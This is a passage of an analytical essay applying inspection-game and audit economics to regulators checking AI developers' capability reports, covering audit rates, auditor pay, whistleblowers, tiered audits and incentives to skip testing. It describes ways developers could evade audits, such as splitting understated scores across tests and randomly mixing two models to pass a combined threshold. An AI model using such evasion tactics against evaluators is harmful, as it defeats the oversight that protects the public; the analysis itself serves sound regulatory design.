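Suppose the auditor can commit in advance to auditing just over 25% of reports. A developer that conceals then loses slightly more than 100 on average, compared with 100 for reporting honestly, so every developer reports honestly. The auditor spends 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 per report and has no other losses. Its average loss without commitment was 2, so commitment saves it 1.5 per report, even though the audit rate is almost the same. Developers lose 100 with or without commitment.

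Commitment also restores the usual effect of penalties. With a sanction of 900, the auditor can commit to inspecting just over 10% of reports, spend 0.2 per report and still get honest reports from everyone.

Von Stengel proves a general version of this in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014). If the inspector prefers compliance to violation at the equilibrium inspection rate, committing to that rate makes the inspector better off and the other party no worse off. At that rate the developer is indifferent between disclosing and concealing, so it could still conceal, but the auditor can make disclosure the developer's better choice by raising the rate slightly.

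The auditor loses far more by setting the inspection rate slightly below the critical rate than by setting it slightly above. Committing to 30% instead of 25% wastes 0.1 per report. Committing to 24% leads every developer to conceal, and the auditor loses 0.24 × 2 + 0.76 × 20, or about 15.7, per report. Since a real regulator can only guess at K and S, it should choose a rate well above its best estimate of the critical rate.

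Developers also need to be able to check that the regulator keeps to its inspection rate after a run of clean audits. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel or another random device whose odds the inspected party can verify. For AI audits, a public lottery to choose which model releases to audit, with a protected budget for the audits, might serve the same purpose.

#### From arms control to model releases

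The theory began with weapons treaties. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector with a fixed number of inspections should spread them over a longer series of events, such as seismic tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. In 1966 Michael Maschler added inspector leadership, in which the inspector commits to a strategy and announces it in advance. According to Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, research moved after 1968 from the test ban to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the problem of accounting for nuclear material. From 1985 the focus moved to treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons. By the time Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) surveyed the field in *Inspection games*, researchers had extended the theory to accounting,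 insurance and pollution. The survey treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can tamper with the data, which also fairly describes a capability evaluation that the developer runs itself.

Dresher's problem carries over to a regulator with a fixed number of audits. Suppose a developer will release four models this year, all above the threshold, and the regulator can afford one audit. The developer can see when the audit has been used and can conceal safely after that, so the average audit rate of 25% is not enough to guarantee honest reports, though it looks about sufficient. Applied to the running example, von Stengel's formulas give audit probabilities of 1/7 for each of the first three releases and 4/7 for the last. If the regulator commits to this schedule, the developer reports honestly until the audit comes. There is a 3/7 chance that the audit comes before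 the last release, leaving at least one model that the developer can understate without risk.

Auditing each release independently, with a probability just over 25%, also requires about one audit a year on average. It never leaves the developer with a safe period, because an audit in March has no effect on the odds in June. A fixed annual quota is therefore a weaker commitment than a fixed probability. However, a fixed probability requires the regulator to have a flexible budget, since it will have to carry out two or more audits in about one year in four.

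*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies arms control directly to AI by modelling a pause in frontier development by two rival countries, each of which could secretly continue. The pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As computing power grows during the pause, a cheating country could break out faster, so its rival needs more monitoring to catch it in time. In Gan's illustrative example, the pause is sustainable until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32, and doubling it makes the pause unsustainable from the start. An audit rate that is high enough today may therefore be too low a year later, even if neither side's motives have changed.

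### Auditors with motives of their own

The analysis so far assumes that the auditor bears the full loss from a false report. A private auditing firm or a salaried official may bear little of it. If the auditor loses only 1 from a missed concealment, an audit that costs 2 is never worthwhile. An auditor that has not committed to auditing in advance will then not audit, and every developer will conceal.

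In 1974, Gary Becker and George Stigler described two remedies, punishing enforcers for bad work and rewarding them for success, and preferred rewards. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) argues for a balance. Stronger penalties for wrongful arrest reduce convictions of innocent people but increase crime. If the penalties are too weak, the police investigate carelessly, which also undermines deterrence.

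Rewarding inspectors can also increase violations. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) finds that this happens when the inspector can commit to a strategy and has stronger incentives to enforce the law. The running example shows one way this could happen. Suppose the auditor earns a bounty of 80 for each concealer it catches. If it can't commit to an inspection rate, the bounty lowers concealment to 2/(20 + 80), or 2%. But an auditor that sets its rate in advance earns no bounties from honest developers. If it announces a rate of 24%, all developers conceal, and the auditor makes an average profit of about 3.5 per report instead of losing 0.5.

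#### Bounties and vigilant incentives

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines auditors' pay in a model of regulatory markets for AI, in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must each hire a licensed private auditor to check that they meet them. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. A high-quality auditor has a 60% chance of detecting unsafe behaviour, but its costs exceed its fees by 1. A low-quality auditor breaks even and detects nothing.

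The companies are racing to bring a new AI capability to market. In the main example, a company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but runs a 60% risk of disaster, and an auditor that catches it slows it to half the speed of a safe company. At these values, society would prefer companies to be safe, but without good auditors they choose not to be. Companies see how good their auditor is before they act, so they can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the auditor is high-quality. Auditors and companies tend to copy more successful peers and occasionally try something new. The model's output is how much time the market spends in each state over the long run.

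The government can't directly tell good auditors from bad ones. It can offer a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company an auditor catches, or it can pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back if it finds that the auditor let an unsafe company through. Bova and colleagues call the second scheme a vigilant incentive. The table shows an auditor's average profit under each scheme.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: high-quality | Bounty: low-quality | Vigilant: high-quality | Vigilant: low-quality |
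|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is high-quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With the bounty, the low-quality auditor does better than the high-quality one in every row. A bounty of 2 would make good auditing profitable as long as companies were always unsafe, since −1 + 0.6 × 2 = 0.2. But companies would then learn to behave well in front of good auditors, who would catch nobody and return to −1. As in the inspection game, the auditor loses its income once it deters violations. In the long run, no auditor invests in quality, and companies behave as if there were no auditors.

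The vigilant incentive pays auditors for deterring unsafe behaviour. When companies are safe only in front of high-quality auditors, a high-quality auditor keeps its payment and earns 0.2, while a low-quality one has to return the money. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being high-quality, which is 1 here. Many auditors then choose high quality and many companies become safe, but not all, because standards slip once companies are safe regardless of who audits them. A low-quality auditor then has no unsafe behaviour to miss and earns 1.2 (top row of the table), so unsafe behaviour can return.

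In the model, generous payments lead auditors to slow companies down even where the risk is low and faster development would benefit society. A government that did all the auditing itself would stop unsafe behaviour more completely but would slow down far more companies needlessly. Needless delay matters less if an AI disaster would harm many people outside the company, and higher payments are then justified.

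Two features of the model make its favorable results less certain for capability reports. Bova and colleagues (2024), in the published version of the paper, find that the benefits weaken when there are only about 10 AI companies instead of 50, and the frontier has few developers. The vigilant scheme also relies on the government to discover the auditor's mistakes, which it always does in the table. An accident may reveal that a product is unsafe, but an understated capability might never be discovered.

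If the government discovers only a share x of missed cases, a careless auditor keeps its payment g the rest of the time. Being good is more profitable only if g − 1 > g × (1 − x), or

g > 1 / x

With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83% of the misses. If it discovers only a quarter of them, the payment has to exceed 4. A fine for negligent auditors, on top of repayment, would have the same effect with less public spending. Either way, the government needs an independent way to test models, such as repeating a sample of audits with a larger elicitation budget.

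#### When the developer pays the auditor

Bova and colleagues expect that in an open market AI companies would pay more to auditors who seem likely to judge them favourably. Such an auditor may notice an understatement and say nothing. Suppose a satisfied client brings the auditor future work worth 5, and the regulator has a 10% chance of later discovering its silence. The auditor will speak up only if the penalty for silence is above 50. If half of all auditors stay silent, a detection accuracy of 0.8 becomes 0.4 in practice, and the audit rate needed for honest reporting doubles from 31% to 62.5%. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a reform of this kind of arrangement among environmental auditors.

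A developer caught by its auditor would save 400 if the auditor kept quiet, so it could offer the auditor far more than 5. Raising the sanction to 900 would increase that saving to 1,000. Heavy penalties therefore make collusion more tempting unless the auditor's own penalties and rewards rise with them. Agarwal and colleagues recall that Becker and Stigler proposed rewarding enforcers well enough that collusion would not pay.

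### Insiders as a source of detection

Employees can also expose a false report. Suppose 20 employees know that a report is false, and each has an independent 1% chance of telling the regulator in time. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. The audit rate needed for honest reporting then falls from 25% to about 8%. If legal protection or a reward raises each person's chance to 2%, the combined chance is 33%, and developers would report honestly without audits.

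When there is an 18% chance that an insider speaks up, an auditor that has not committed to an audit rate has less to lose by skipping an audit, so it audits less often. Audits fall to 8%, concealment rises from 10% to about 12%, and undiscovered concealment rises from 7.5% to about 9%. Whistleblowers help most when the regulator keeps its audit rate up, or when they are so likely to come forward that audits hardly matter.

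Bounties work better for insiders than for auditors. An auditing firm has to invest in tools and staff before it can catch a violation, and it loses that investment if every developer complies. An employee who has seen the test logs already has the evidence. Employees' best evidence will concern hidden results and incidents. They can also reveal that the company skipped a test or kept its elicitation budget small, but they can't disclose a capability that nobody at the company has found.

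Many technology companies already pay outsiders who find security flaws in their products. Bova and colleagues think these bug bounties avoid the problem in their model because companies offer them voluntarily and rarely face consequences for the flaws found. The problem could arise if a regulator began to punish companies based on the results. Bounties also give people a reason to exaggerate or invent violations, especially when real ones are scarce.

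A fine-insured bounty goes further by giving anyone who proves a violation a reward from the violator's fine and requiring every company to carry insurance that covers the fine. In the running example, an employee with proof of a false report could collect up to 300, even if the developer was short of cash. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect its client before selling the policy, which adds another chance to detect a violation. But because the insurer pays the fine, the developer has a financial reason to be honest only if its premium depends on what the insurer finds, or if it has to pay part of the fine itself.

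## Which capability reports to audit, and how often

In the inspection games, every report has the same chance of an audit, but an auditor can usually read a report before deciding whether to check it. A developer that declares a harmless model may be hiding much more than one that declares a very dangerous model. Economists study this problem as costly state verification, in which one party knows the true state and another can learn it only by paying for a check.

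### From fixed rules to random audits

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, wanted to explain why many financial contracts are so simple. Closely held firms mostly issue bonds, which pay a fixed sum unless the firm goes bankrupt, rather than promise lenders a share of whatever a project earns. In Townsend's model, only the firm sees what the project earned, and outsiders need a costly audit to find out. The two sides agree in advance which results will lead to an audit and what the firm will pay in each case.

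If two unaudited results carried different payments, the firm would always claim the one with the lower payment. Every unaudited result must therefore carry the same payment, and a firm that wants to pay less must be audited. Under some further assumptions about costs and attitudes to risk, the best contract audits every result below a cut-off and none above it. A bond works this way, with bankruptcy as the audit. Insurance with a deductible follows the same logic, because insurers don't assess losses too small to claim for.

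Applied to capability reports, Townsend's rule treats a claim of low capability as a request for relief. Suppose the bottom, middle and top tiers of models carry burdens of 0, 40 and 100 for their developers. Every developer bears the full 100 unless it claims a lower tier, and the regulator audits every such claim. If 100 new models include 60 in the bottom tier, 30 in the middle and 10 at the top, the regulator must do 90 audits.

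Most of those audits are unnecessary. A liar who is certain to be caught usually loses far more than the lie would have gained, so the auditor can check less often and still deter lying. In his own article, Townsend used a two-outcome example to prove that random audits can leave both sides better off, and he called this "a major criticism" of the fixed rule.

*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) works out how an authority should use random audits to collect money from people whose wealth it does not know. The authority chooses what each person pays before an audit, how likely an audit is, and what the person pays afterwards. Persico and Sahuguet (2012) note that this lets the authority make the audit depend on what the person reports. In Border and Sobel's efficient schemes, people who report more wealth pay more and face fewer audits, and people generally get a rebate after an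 audit. Mookherjee and Png (1989) studied taxes and insurance and also found, under very general conditions, that the authority should audit some reports at random and reward people who are found to have told the truth.

### A formula for capability tiers

Kaplow and Shavell brought this idea into law enforcement by extending their model to many harmful acts, each with its own charge. Someone who reports act j pays a charge r_j, and the authority then audits the report with probability p_j. If the report was true, there is nothing more to pay. If it was false, the person pays enough extra to bring the total to s̄, the most that the authority can take from anyone. A false report of act j therefore costs, on average,

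r_j + p_j × (s̄ − r_j)

The people with the most to gain from such a report are those whose true act carries the highest charge, r̄. An audit rate that makes lying cost them r̄ on average will deter everyone else too. The lowest rate that does this is

p_j = (r̄ − r_j) / (s̄ − r_j)

For capability reports, the burden replaces the charge. Let s̄ be 500, including the burden a concealer must bear once an audit exposes it.

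| Tier reported | Burden | Calculation | Audit rate | Expected audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 0 | 100 / 500 | 0.20 | 12 of 60 |
| Middle | 40 | 60 / 460 | 0.13 | 4 of 30 |
| Top | 100 | 0 / 400 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

About 16 audits now achieve what previously took 90. Reports of no dangerous capability most need auditing, while reports of top-tier capability need none. But a regulator may well focus on the models that developers have already called dangerous. Anthropic's commitment to outside review, for instance, covers only models that the company itself has placed past a threshold.

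The regulator may still have good reasons to inspect a top-tier developer. The formula covers only whether the report understates the model's capabilities, so the regulator might also want to check that the promised safeguards exist. The formula also assumes that no developer gains by exaggerating, which may be wrong if a reputation for dangerous capability attracts customers or investors.

The bottom-tier rate is 20% because some developers claiming that tier might have a top-tier model. A developer with a middle-tier model saves only 40 by claiming the bottom tier, so an audit rate of 40/500, or 8%, would deter it from doing so. If the regulator could use the amount of computing power spent on training to rule out a top-tier model, it could safely audit that developer at the lower rate. It would need to be confident in the inference, though, since a developer that found a way to train a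 top-tier model with less computing power would face too few audits.

Heavier duties in the top tier mean that reports in every lower tier need more frequent audits. If the top burden rises from 100 to 150, the audit rates rise to 30% for the bottom tier and 24% for the middle. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) finds a similar connection in bankruptcy, where the rule for dividing the estate also determines how much a claimant can gain by exaggerating. A regulator that designs its tiers without considering audits may therefore commit itself to more audits than it can pay for.

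Lying can also have a direct cost, as in work by Kartik (2009) described in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026). In one example, that cost grows with the distance from the truth. If a developer had to spend 20 on a convincing false record to report a top-tier model as bottom-tier, the required audit rate would fall from 20% to 16%. Requiring detailed records could therefore reduce the number of audits needed, provided that the records are harder to fake than a one-line assurance.

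#### Paying honest developers after an audit

Border and Sobel's rebates reduce the number of audits further. Suppose the middle tier's burden of 40 were a cash fee. The regulator could raise the fee to about 45.5 and refund it to any developer that passes an audit. With an audit rate of 12%, an honest developer would still pay 40 on average. A developer hiding a top-tier model would pay 45.5 if it wasn't audited and 500 if it was, for an average of 100. The refund lowers the audit rate from 13% to 12%. A regulator can't refund the cost of safeguards, so rebates work only for money paid to the regulator, such as a registration fee or a deposit.

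In Border and Sobel's model, the authority cannot pay anyone more than it has collected from that person. Kaplow and Shavell point out that Mookherjee and Png dropped this restriction. In the example, the regulator could charge every bottom-tier developer 20 and pay 100 to each one that passes an audit. An audit rate of 16.7% would then be enough, and honest developers would break even on average. With a fee of 90, the audit rate would fall to 2.4%, but the reward would have to rise to 3,600 ($3.6 billion).

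In principle the regulator could keep auditing less and offering larger rewards after an audit until it hardly audited anyone. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, found the same problem in contracts between a customer and an AI provider that might secretly use a cheaper model. The customer could always do slightly better by inspecting less often and promising more after an inspection, so no best contract exists. One of their solutions caps the payment after an inspection at the payment without one. Another assumes that the customer cannot commit to an inspection rate. Mookherjee and Png limited rewards by assuming that people dislike risk, which also seems realistic for a young company that would receive billions of dollars only if it were audited.

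### Auditing on a fixed budget

The formula gives the number of audits a regulator needs, but an agency may be able to afford fewer. Earlier researchers who studied limited budgets, including Estornell and colleagues (2021), generally looked for audit policies that encourage truthful reports. The same audit policy can have several equilibria, and in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) assume that the people reporting settle on the one that is worst for the auditor.

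One of their examples is an American benefits programme for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, which gives applicants a reason to understate what they own. In the model, everyone who lies chooses the false report that pays best after allowing for audits. People who would receive at least that much by telling the truth have no reason to lie.

The danger on a small budget is that false reports protect one another. Twelve audits cover 20% of bottom-tier reports if only the 60 developers with bottom-tier models claim that tier. If all 100 developers claim it, the same 12 audits cover only 12%. Das and colleagues calculate the budget at or below which everyone claiming the best-paid category is an equilibrium, whatever the audit policy. It is the number of reports multiplied by

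(gain from claiming the best category instead of the next best) / (penalty for a false claim to the best category)

In the running example, this is 100 × 40/500, or 8 audits. If all 100 developers claim the bottom tier and the regulator audits 8, each developer faces an 8% chance of an audit. A developer with a middle-tier model saves 40 by lying and expects to lose 40, so it has no reason to change its report. A developer with a top-tier model saves more by lying than it expects to lose.

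With a larger budget, the regulator can prevent this by announcing that it will move all its audits to the bottom tier whenever too many developers claim it. With between about 8 and 16 audits, it can keep developers in the middle tier honest but not those in the top tier. It needs about 16 to keep everyone honest. But to know how many claims are too many, it needs a good estimate of how many models belong in the bottom tier. That estimate is hard to get for frontier AI, because each generation of models may differ from the last.

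Das and colleagues also assume so many participants that one person's report does not noticeably change anyone else's chance of an audit. With five or six developers, each report would change the others' chances, so the figure of 8 is only a rough guide. Even so, false reports should become safer for developers if the number of model releases grows while the regulator's capacity stays fixed.

An example from the same paper again shows why an auditor should stay above the critical rate. The auditor's payoff is close to 1.88 just above that rate. Exactly at the rate, people are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so they may all lie, and the payoff can drop to 0.25.

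A cheap screening test can reduce the cost of auditing. In Saig and colleagues' model, the customer starts with a rough test, such as checking the length of an answer, and pays for a thorough evaluation only after certain results. Suppose a regulator has a screening test that costs 0.1 and flags 80% of understated reports but only 10% of honest ones. If the regulator audits a quarter of the flagged reports, a concealer still faces a 20% chance of discovery (0.8 × 0.25), while an honest developer's chance of an audit falls to 2.5%. If a full audit costs 2, as in the inspection game, the average cost per honest report drops from 0.40 to 0.15.

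This works only while developers can't easily evade the screen. If they learn what triggers a flag, and the screen then flags only 20% of understated reports, the regulator has to audit every flagged report. If the screen flags less than 20%, the regulator also has to audit some unflagged reports.

### Audits that make mistakes

The audit rates so far assume that an audit always exposes an understatement. If audits expose only 80% of audited understatements, the bottom-tier rate has to rise from 20% to 25% and the middle-tier rate from 13% to 16%.

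An audit can also wrongly flag a safe model as dangerous. The model might do unusually well on a noisy test, or the auditor might mistake a memorised answer for real ability. In Kaplow and Shavell's one-act model, an audit wrongly clears a guilty person with probability q0 and wrongly convicts an innocent one with probability q1. The deterrent effect of the penalty for the harmful act falls in proportion to q0 + q1. Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence because they reduce the benefit of being innocent.

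Suppose AI developers face two tiers, with burdens of 0 and 100, and lose a total of T when an audit finds against them. Audits expose 80% of understatements and wrongly flag 5% of safe models. To deter concealment, the regulator needs an audit rate of 100/(0.8 × T), or 125/T. An honest developer with a safe model then loses 0.05 × 125 = 6.25 on average, whatever T is. A higher sanction allows fewer audits, so fewer honest developers are wrongly penalized, but each of them loses more. Having a safe model now saves a developer 93.75 on average instead of 100.

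If developers are indifferent to risk and fines only transfer money, the highest possible sanction is still the best, because it allows fewer audits. But a very large wrongful sanction may bankrupt a sound company or scare others out of the market. Suppose a wrongful sanction of T does T²/4,000 of damage to society, which is 40 for a sanction of 400 and 160 for one of 800. An audit costs 2. The last three columns give the average costs per honest report of a safe model.

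| Total sanction (T) | Audit rate | Cost of audits | Damage from wrongful sanctions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | 1.25 | 0.31 | 1.56 |
| 400 | 31% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 800 | 16% | 0.31 | 1.25 | 1.56 |

Without false positives, a sanction of 800 would be the best of the three, and a higher one would be better still. If audits wrongly flag 5% of safe models, the best sanction is 400, and if they wrongly flag 20%, it is 200. The exact figures depend on the assumed damage, which nobody has measured for AI developers, but it is clear enough that a less reliable test strengthens the case for smaller sanctions and more frequent audits. Kaplow and Shavell likewise say that lower sanctions may be best when audits make mistakes and people dislike risk or face imprisonment. Das and colleagues find that higher penalties can only help the auditor, but the audits in their model never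 convict an honest person.

False positives can also lead developers to exaggerate their models' capabilities. In the three-tier example, with a maximum sanction of 500 and a bottom-tier audit rate of 25%, a developer whose model is just inside the bottom tier might face a 40% chance that an audit would wrongly place it in the middle tier. An honest report would cost it 0.25 × 0.4 × 500 = 50 on average, so it would rather claim the middle tier and bear a burden of 40. The public gets some extra safeguards, but the developer pays for precautions its model does not need, and the regulator gets a false picture of the industry.

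Dishonest developers can exploit noise too. Honest tests vary, so an auditor might ignore a small gap between its own score and the developer's. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows that when bigger fakes are easier to detect, splitting a fake across several measures can be safer than concentrating it on one. For example, suppose the chance of detection is 9% for a score that is 30 points too low and 36% for one that is 60 points too low. A developer that needs to hide 60 points in total can reduce its chance of discovery from 36% to about 17% by taking 30 points from each of two tests instead of all 60 from one. An auditor that sets a separate tolerance for each test could therefore miss a developer that reports slightly low scores on all of them, so it should also check whether the developer's scores tend to be lower than its own.

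### Rules that combine several tests

The tiers in the examples rank models on a single scale. Real safety policies cover several dangers, and a model generally needs safeguards if it crosses the threshold for any one of them. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) show in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that a regulator can't always enforce such a rule through incentives alone.

In Singh and colleagues' model, the regulator cannot look inside an AI system and sees only a sample of its behaviour. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the provider may earn, up to a cap, for each possible test result. The provider knows how likely its system is to produce each result, which is called the system's evidence distribution. The regulator wants a menu that offers every compliant provider a profit but keeps out every non-compliant one,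 because none of them can expect to earn back the fee.

Such a menu is possible if and only if the evidence distributions of all non-compliant systems form a closed, convex set. Convex means that any random mixture of two non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a system is also non-compliant if non-compliant systems can resemble it arbitrarily closely.

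Suppose a regulator tests how often a system gives dangerous help, and fails any system with a rate of 10% or more in either cybersecurity or biology. One model gives dangerous help 16% of the time in cybersecurity and never in biology. A second does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider's system that sends each request to one of the two at random has a rate of 8% in each field and passes.

If the mixture is compliant, some licence must let it earn more than the fee on average. The mixture's average earnings are halfway between those of the two models under the same licence, so at least one of the models must also earn more than the fee. Whatever licences the regulator offers, it therefore has to let in a non-compliant provider or shut out a compliant one.

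A rule that fails a system for failing any one of several tests usually causes this problem because it combines the sets of systems that fail each test. Each set may be convex, but a mixture of systems from two different sets can fall outside both. Failing only the systems that fail every test would avoid this problem, since the overlap of convex sets is always convex, but it would pass a model that was extremely dangerous in just one field.

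Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem. The regulator can treat all mixtures of failing systems as failing. In the example, this means rejecting any system whose two rates average 5% or more, which also excludes an honest provider with a rate of 6% in each field. Or it can replace the separate limits with a combined measure, such as a limit of 10% on the average, which both of the original models would pass with averages of 8%. Neither option preserves the original rule, so the regulator has to choose between rejecting some systems that meet it and accepting some that don't.

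In one simulation, a regulator had three forbidden distributions and a provider mixed them equally. The regulator granted a licence when it compared the mixture with each of the three separately, but not when it also counted mixtures as forbidden. Another test used image classifiers that were supposed to identify birds without relying on the background. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the compliant classifier's licence reached the cap as evidence accumulated, and the non-compliant one never earned back its fee.

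The fee and the cap determine how strict the test must be. If passing is worth 250 and entry costs 15, a non-compliant provider must have no more than a 6% chance of passing. If passing were worth 15,000, the limit would be 0.1%. A successful frontier model can earn far more than any plausible registration fee, so a scheme like this would need either extremely reliable tests or a much larger sum at stake, such as a deposit that the provider loses if it fails the test.

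Noise also keeps some honest providers out of the market. In another experiment, the rule allowed a system's positive prediction rates for two groups to differ by at most 0.6. Because the regulator used an imperfect estimate of this gap, providers entered only when their true gap was about 0.45 or less.

Mixing may be a more serious loophole for dangerous capabilities than it appears from the averages. A user who wants help with a cyberattack can ask the same question several times. If each attempt goes at random to one of two models, three attempts have an 87.5% chance of reaching the more dangerous one at least once. A regulator with access to the developer's systems could largely close the loophole by testing each model separately. A regulator that sees only the combined output would have to look at the worst behaviour over repeated attempts as well as the average.

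## Whether a developer will run the test at all

The audit rates calculated so far assume that a developer knows whether its model crosses a capability threshold. It learns this by testing, and it can choose not to test. If a bad result brings a burden that a missing result does not, a developer may prefer not to find out. Economists call this strategic ignorance. A duty to report findings can encourage it, because the duty falls only on developers with findings.

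### The cost of finding out

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is above the threshold. A test costs 3 and always gives the right answer. The burden is 100 and the concealment sanction is 300, as before. An audit exposes an unreported dangerous model with probability 0.25, which is just enough to make a developer report a model it knows is dangerous.

A developer that tests and reports honestly expects to pay

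3 + 0.3 × 100 = 33

A developer that doesn't test can truthfully say that it has no evidence of a dangerous capability. Its model is still dangerous 30% of the time, and an audit then reveals this a quarter of the time. If the developer has to bear the burden at that point but pays no sanction, because it told no lie, its expected cost is

0.3 × 0.25 × 100 = 7.5

The developer therefore saves 25.5 by not running the test. An audit rate high enough to stop developers lying about their results is far too low to make them run the test.

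The regulator could also punish a developer whose untested model turns out to be dangerous. For testing to cost no more than ignorance, this sanction must be at least 340:

0.3 × 0.25 × (100 + 340) = 33

So the penalty for not knowing has to be higher than the penalty of 300 for lying. A penalty of 300 would cost an ignorant developer 30 on average, but the developer has also saved the 3 that a test costs. It saves that 3 every time and pays the penalty only 7.5% of the time, so the penalty has to rise by 3/0.075, or 40, to 340.

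Punishing ignorance more than deceit would look unjust. The regulator could avoid this by setting the sanction at 340 in both cases, and it would then not have to prove what the developer knew. Or it could keep the sanction at 300 for both and raise the chance of discovery from 0.25 to 0.275. Paying for the test would achieve little, since the test accounts for only 3 of the 25.5 that the developer saves by not testing.

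The sanction needed to make a developer test is higher for models that are probably safe. If the developer puts the chance of danger at 5%, testing is worthwhile for it only with a sanction of at least 540. The test may still be worthwhile for society at that probability. If a dangerous model without safeguards does harm H, and safeguards costing 100 would prevent it, a test costing 3 is worth running whenever H is above 160.

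A developer may also test to avoid liability for accidents. Suppose an unsafeguarded dangerous model has a 15% chance of causing an accident for which the developer would owe 1,000. If an audit would lead to safeguards in time, ignorance now costs 7.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 × 150, or about 41, and the developer tests. If the developer could pay only 500 before going bankrupt, ignorance would cost about 24 and it wouldn't test.

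### Choosing how hard to look

Frontier developers do run tests, so their choice is usually how thorough to be. Elicitation effort is the same decision by degrees. Suppose a developer can spend 1.5 on a weaker test that reveals a dangerous capability only half the time. If it honestly reports whatever it finds, and an honest miss goes unpunished, its expected cost is

1.5 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 100) = 20.25

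This is about halfway between the cost of no test (7.5) and the cost of a thorough one (33). The more thorough the test, the worse off the developer is, so it runs the least thorough test it can. It never has to lie, and its records will show a test that found nothing.

The final improvements in elicitation may also be the most expensive. Suppose a developer already has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models. Catching the rest would cost another 10 and add 6 to the developer's expected burden, for a total of 16. The sanction for an honest miss would have to be about 967 to make this worthwhile. A penalty large enough to get developers to run a decent test may therefore be too small to get them to run a very good one.

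Like the token budget, a tester's choice of software can change the result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of memory flaw. Another team gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work and connects it to tools. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that there is no principled way to tell whether a tester has brought out everything a model can do.

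#### What thin testing does to estimates of danger

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when testing is too thin. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and give each level a sensitivity r, which describes how well the available tests detect danger at that level. The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test detects. It can be too low but never too high, because the model has no false positives. If the true level is y and the threshold is y*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

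exp(−∫ r(u) du), taken from y* to y

With a constant sensitivity, the chance of a miss is e to the power of minus the sensitivity times the distance past the threshold. For a threshold of 5 and a model at the top of the scale, a sensitivity of 0.5 throughout gives a chance of e^−2.5, or about 8%. If nobody has built good tests for dangers above level 6, and sensitivity there is only 0.1, the chance rises to e^−0.9, or about 41%. Tests that are four times as sensitive up to level 6 bring it down to about 9%, because they usually catch the model just after it crosses the threshold. But if the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested region, those tests don't help much, and the chance of a miss can exceed 80%.

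Competition can create this kind of gap. In one simulation, developers pay for good tests at first, then cut spending on them as the rewards for a quick release grow. The estimates of danger are accurate early on and become badly wrong only around the threshold, by which time outsiders may have come to trust them. Bova and colleagues also warn of motivated reasoning, in which a developer dismisses the first warnings as false positives and then puts its remaining effort into justifying the dismissal.

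The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to determine. Still, the model gives reason to worry that a developer that saves a little on each generation of tests may end up with no good test for the generation that matters.

### Why silence is not always read as bad news

According to a well-known argument, none of this should matter much, because outsiders can punish silence by assuming the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller who has a closed box of zero to 100 apples. The seller can withhold the number but can't lie about it. A label that promises at least six apples must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. By the same logic, a box with no label must be empty. Every seller with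 any apples therefore states the true number. Economists call this process unravelling. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument in the same year.

Suppose insurers charge each AI developer a premium equal to the danger they expect from its model, and the models' danger levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If no developer published its test results, every premium would be 50. Developers with models safer than that would then publish their results to pay less. The average danger among the silent developers would rise to 75, more of them would publish, and this would continue until only the developer with the most dangerous model stayed silent. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) notes that a law requiring disclosure would then be redundant.

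Grossman's argument assumes that the seller knows the quality of the product. In 1985 Ronald Dye studied markets in which some sellers have no information and outsiders can't tell which ones. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2022) describes the result as partial disclosure. Likewise, a developer with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test.

Suppose half of all developers have tested their models. Insurers can't assume the worst about a silent developer, because it is more likely to be untested than to be hiding something. The premium for silence settles at 58.6. Developers whose tests show less danger than that publish their results, and the other 41% of those that tested keep quiet. In general, if a share u of developers is untested, the premium for silence is

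100 / (1 + √u)

Even a few untested developers make it possible for others to hide dangerous results. If 1% are untested, the premium for a developer that reports no result is about 91, and developers with the most dangerous 9% of tested models are still better off not reporting.

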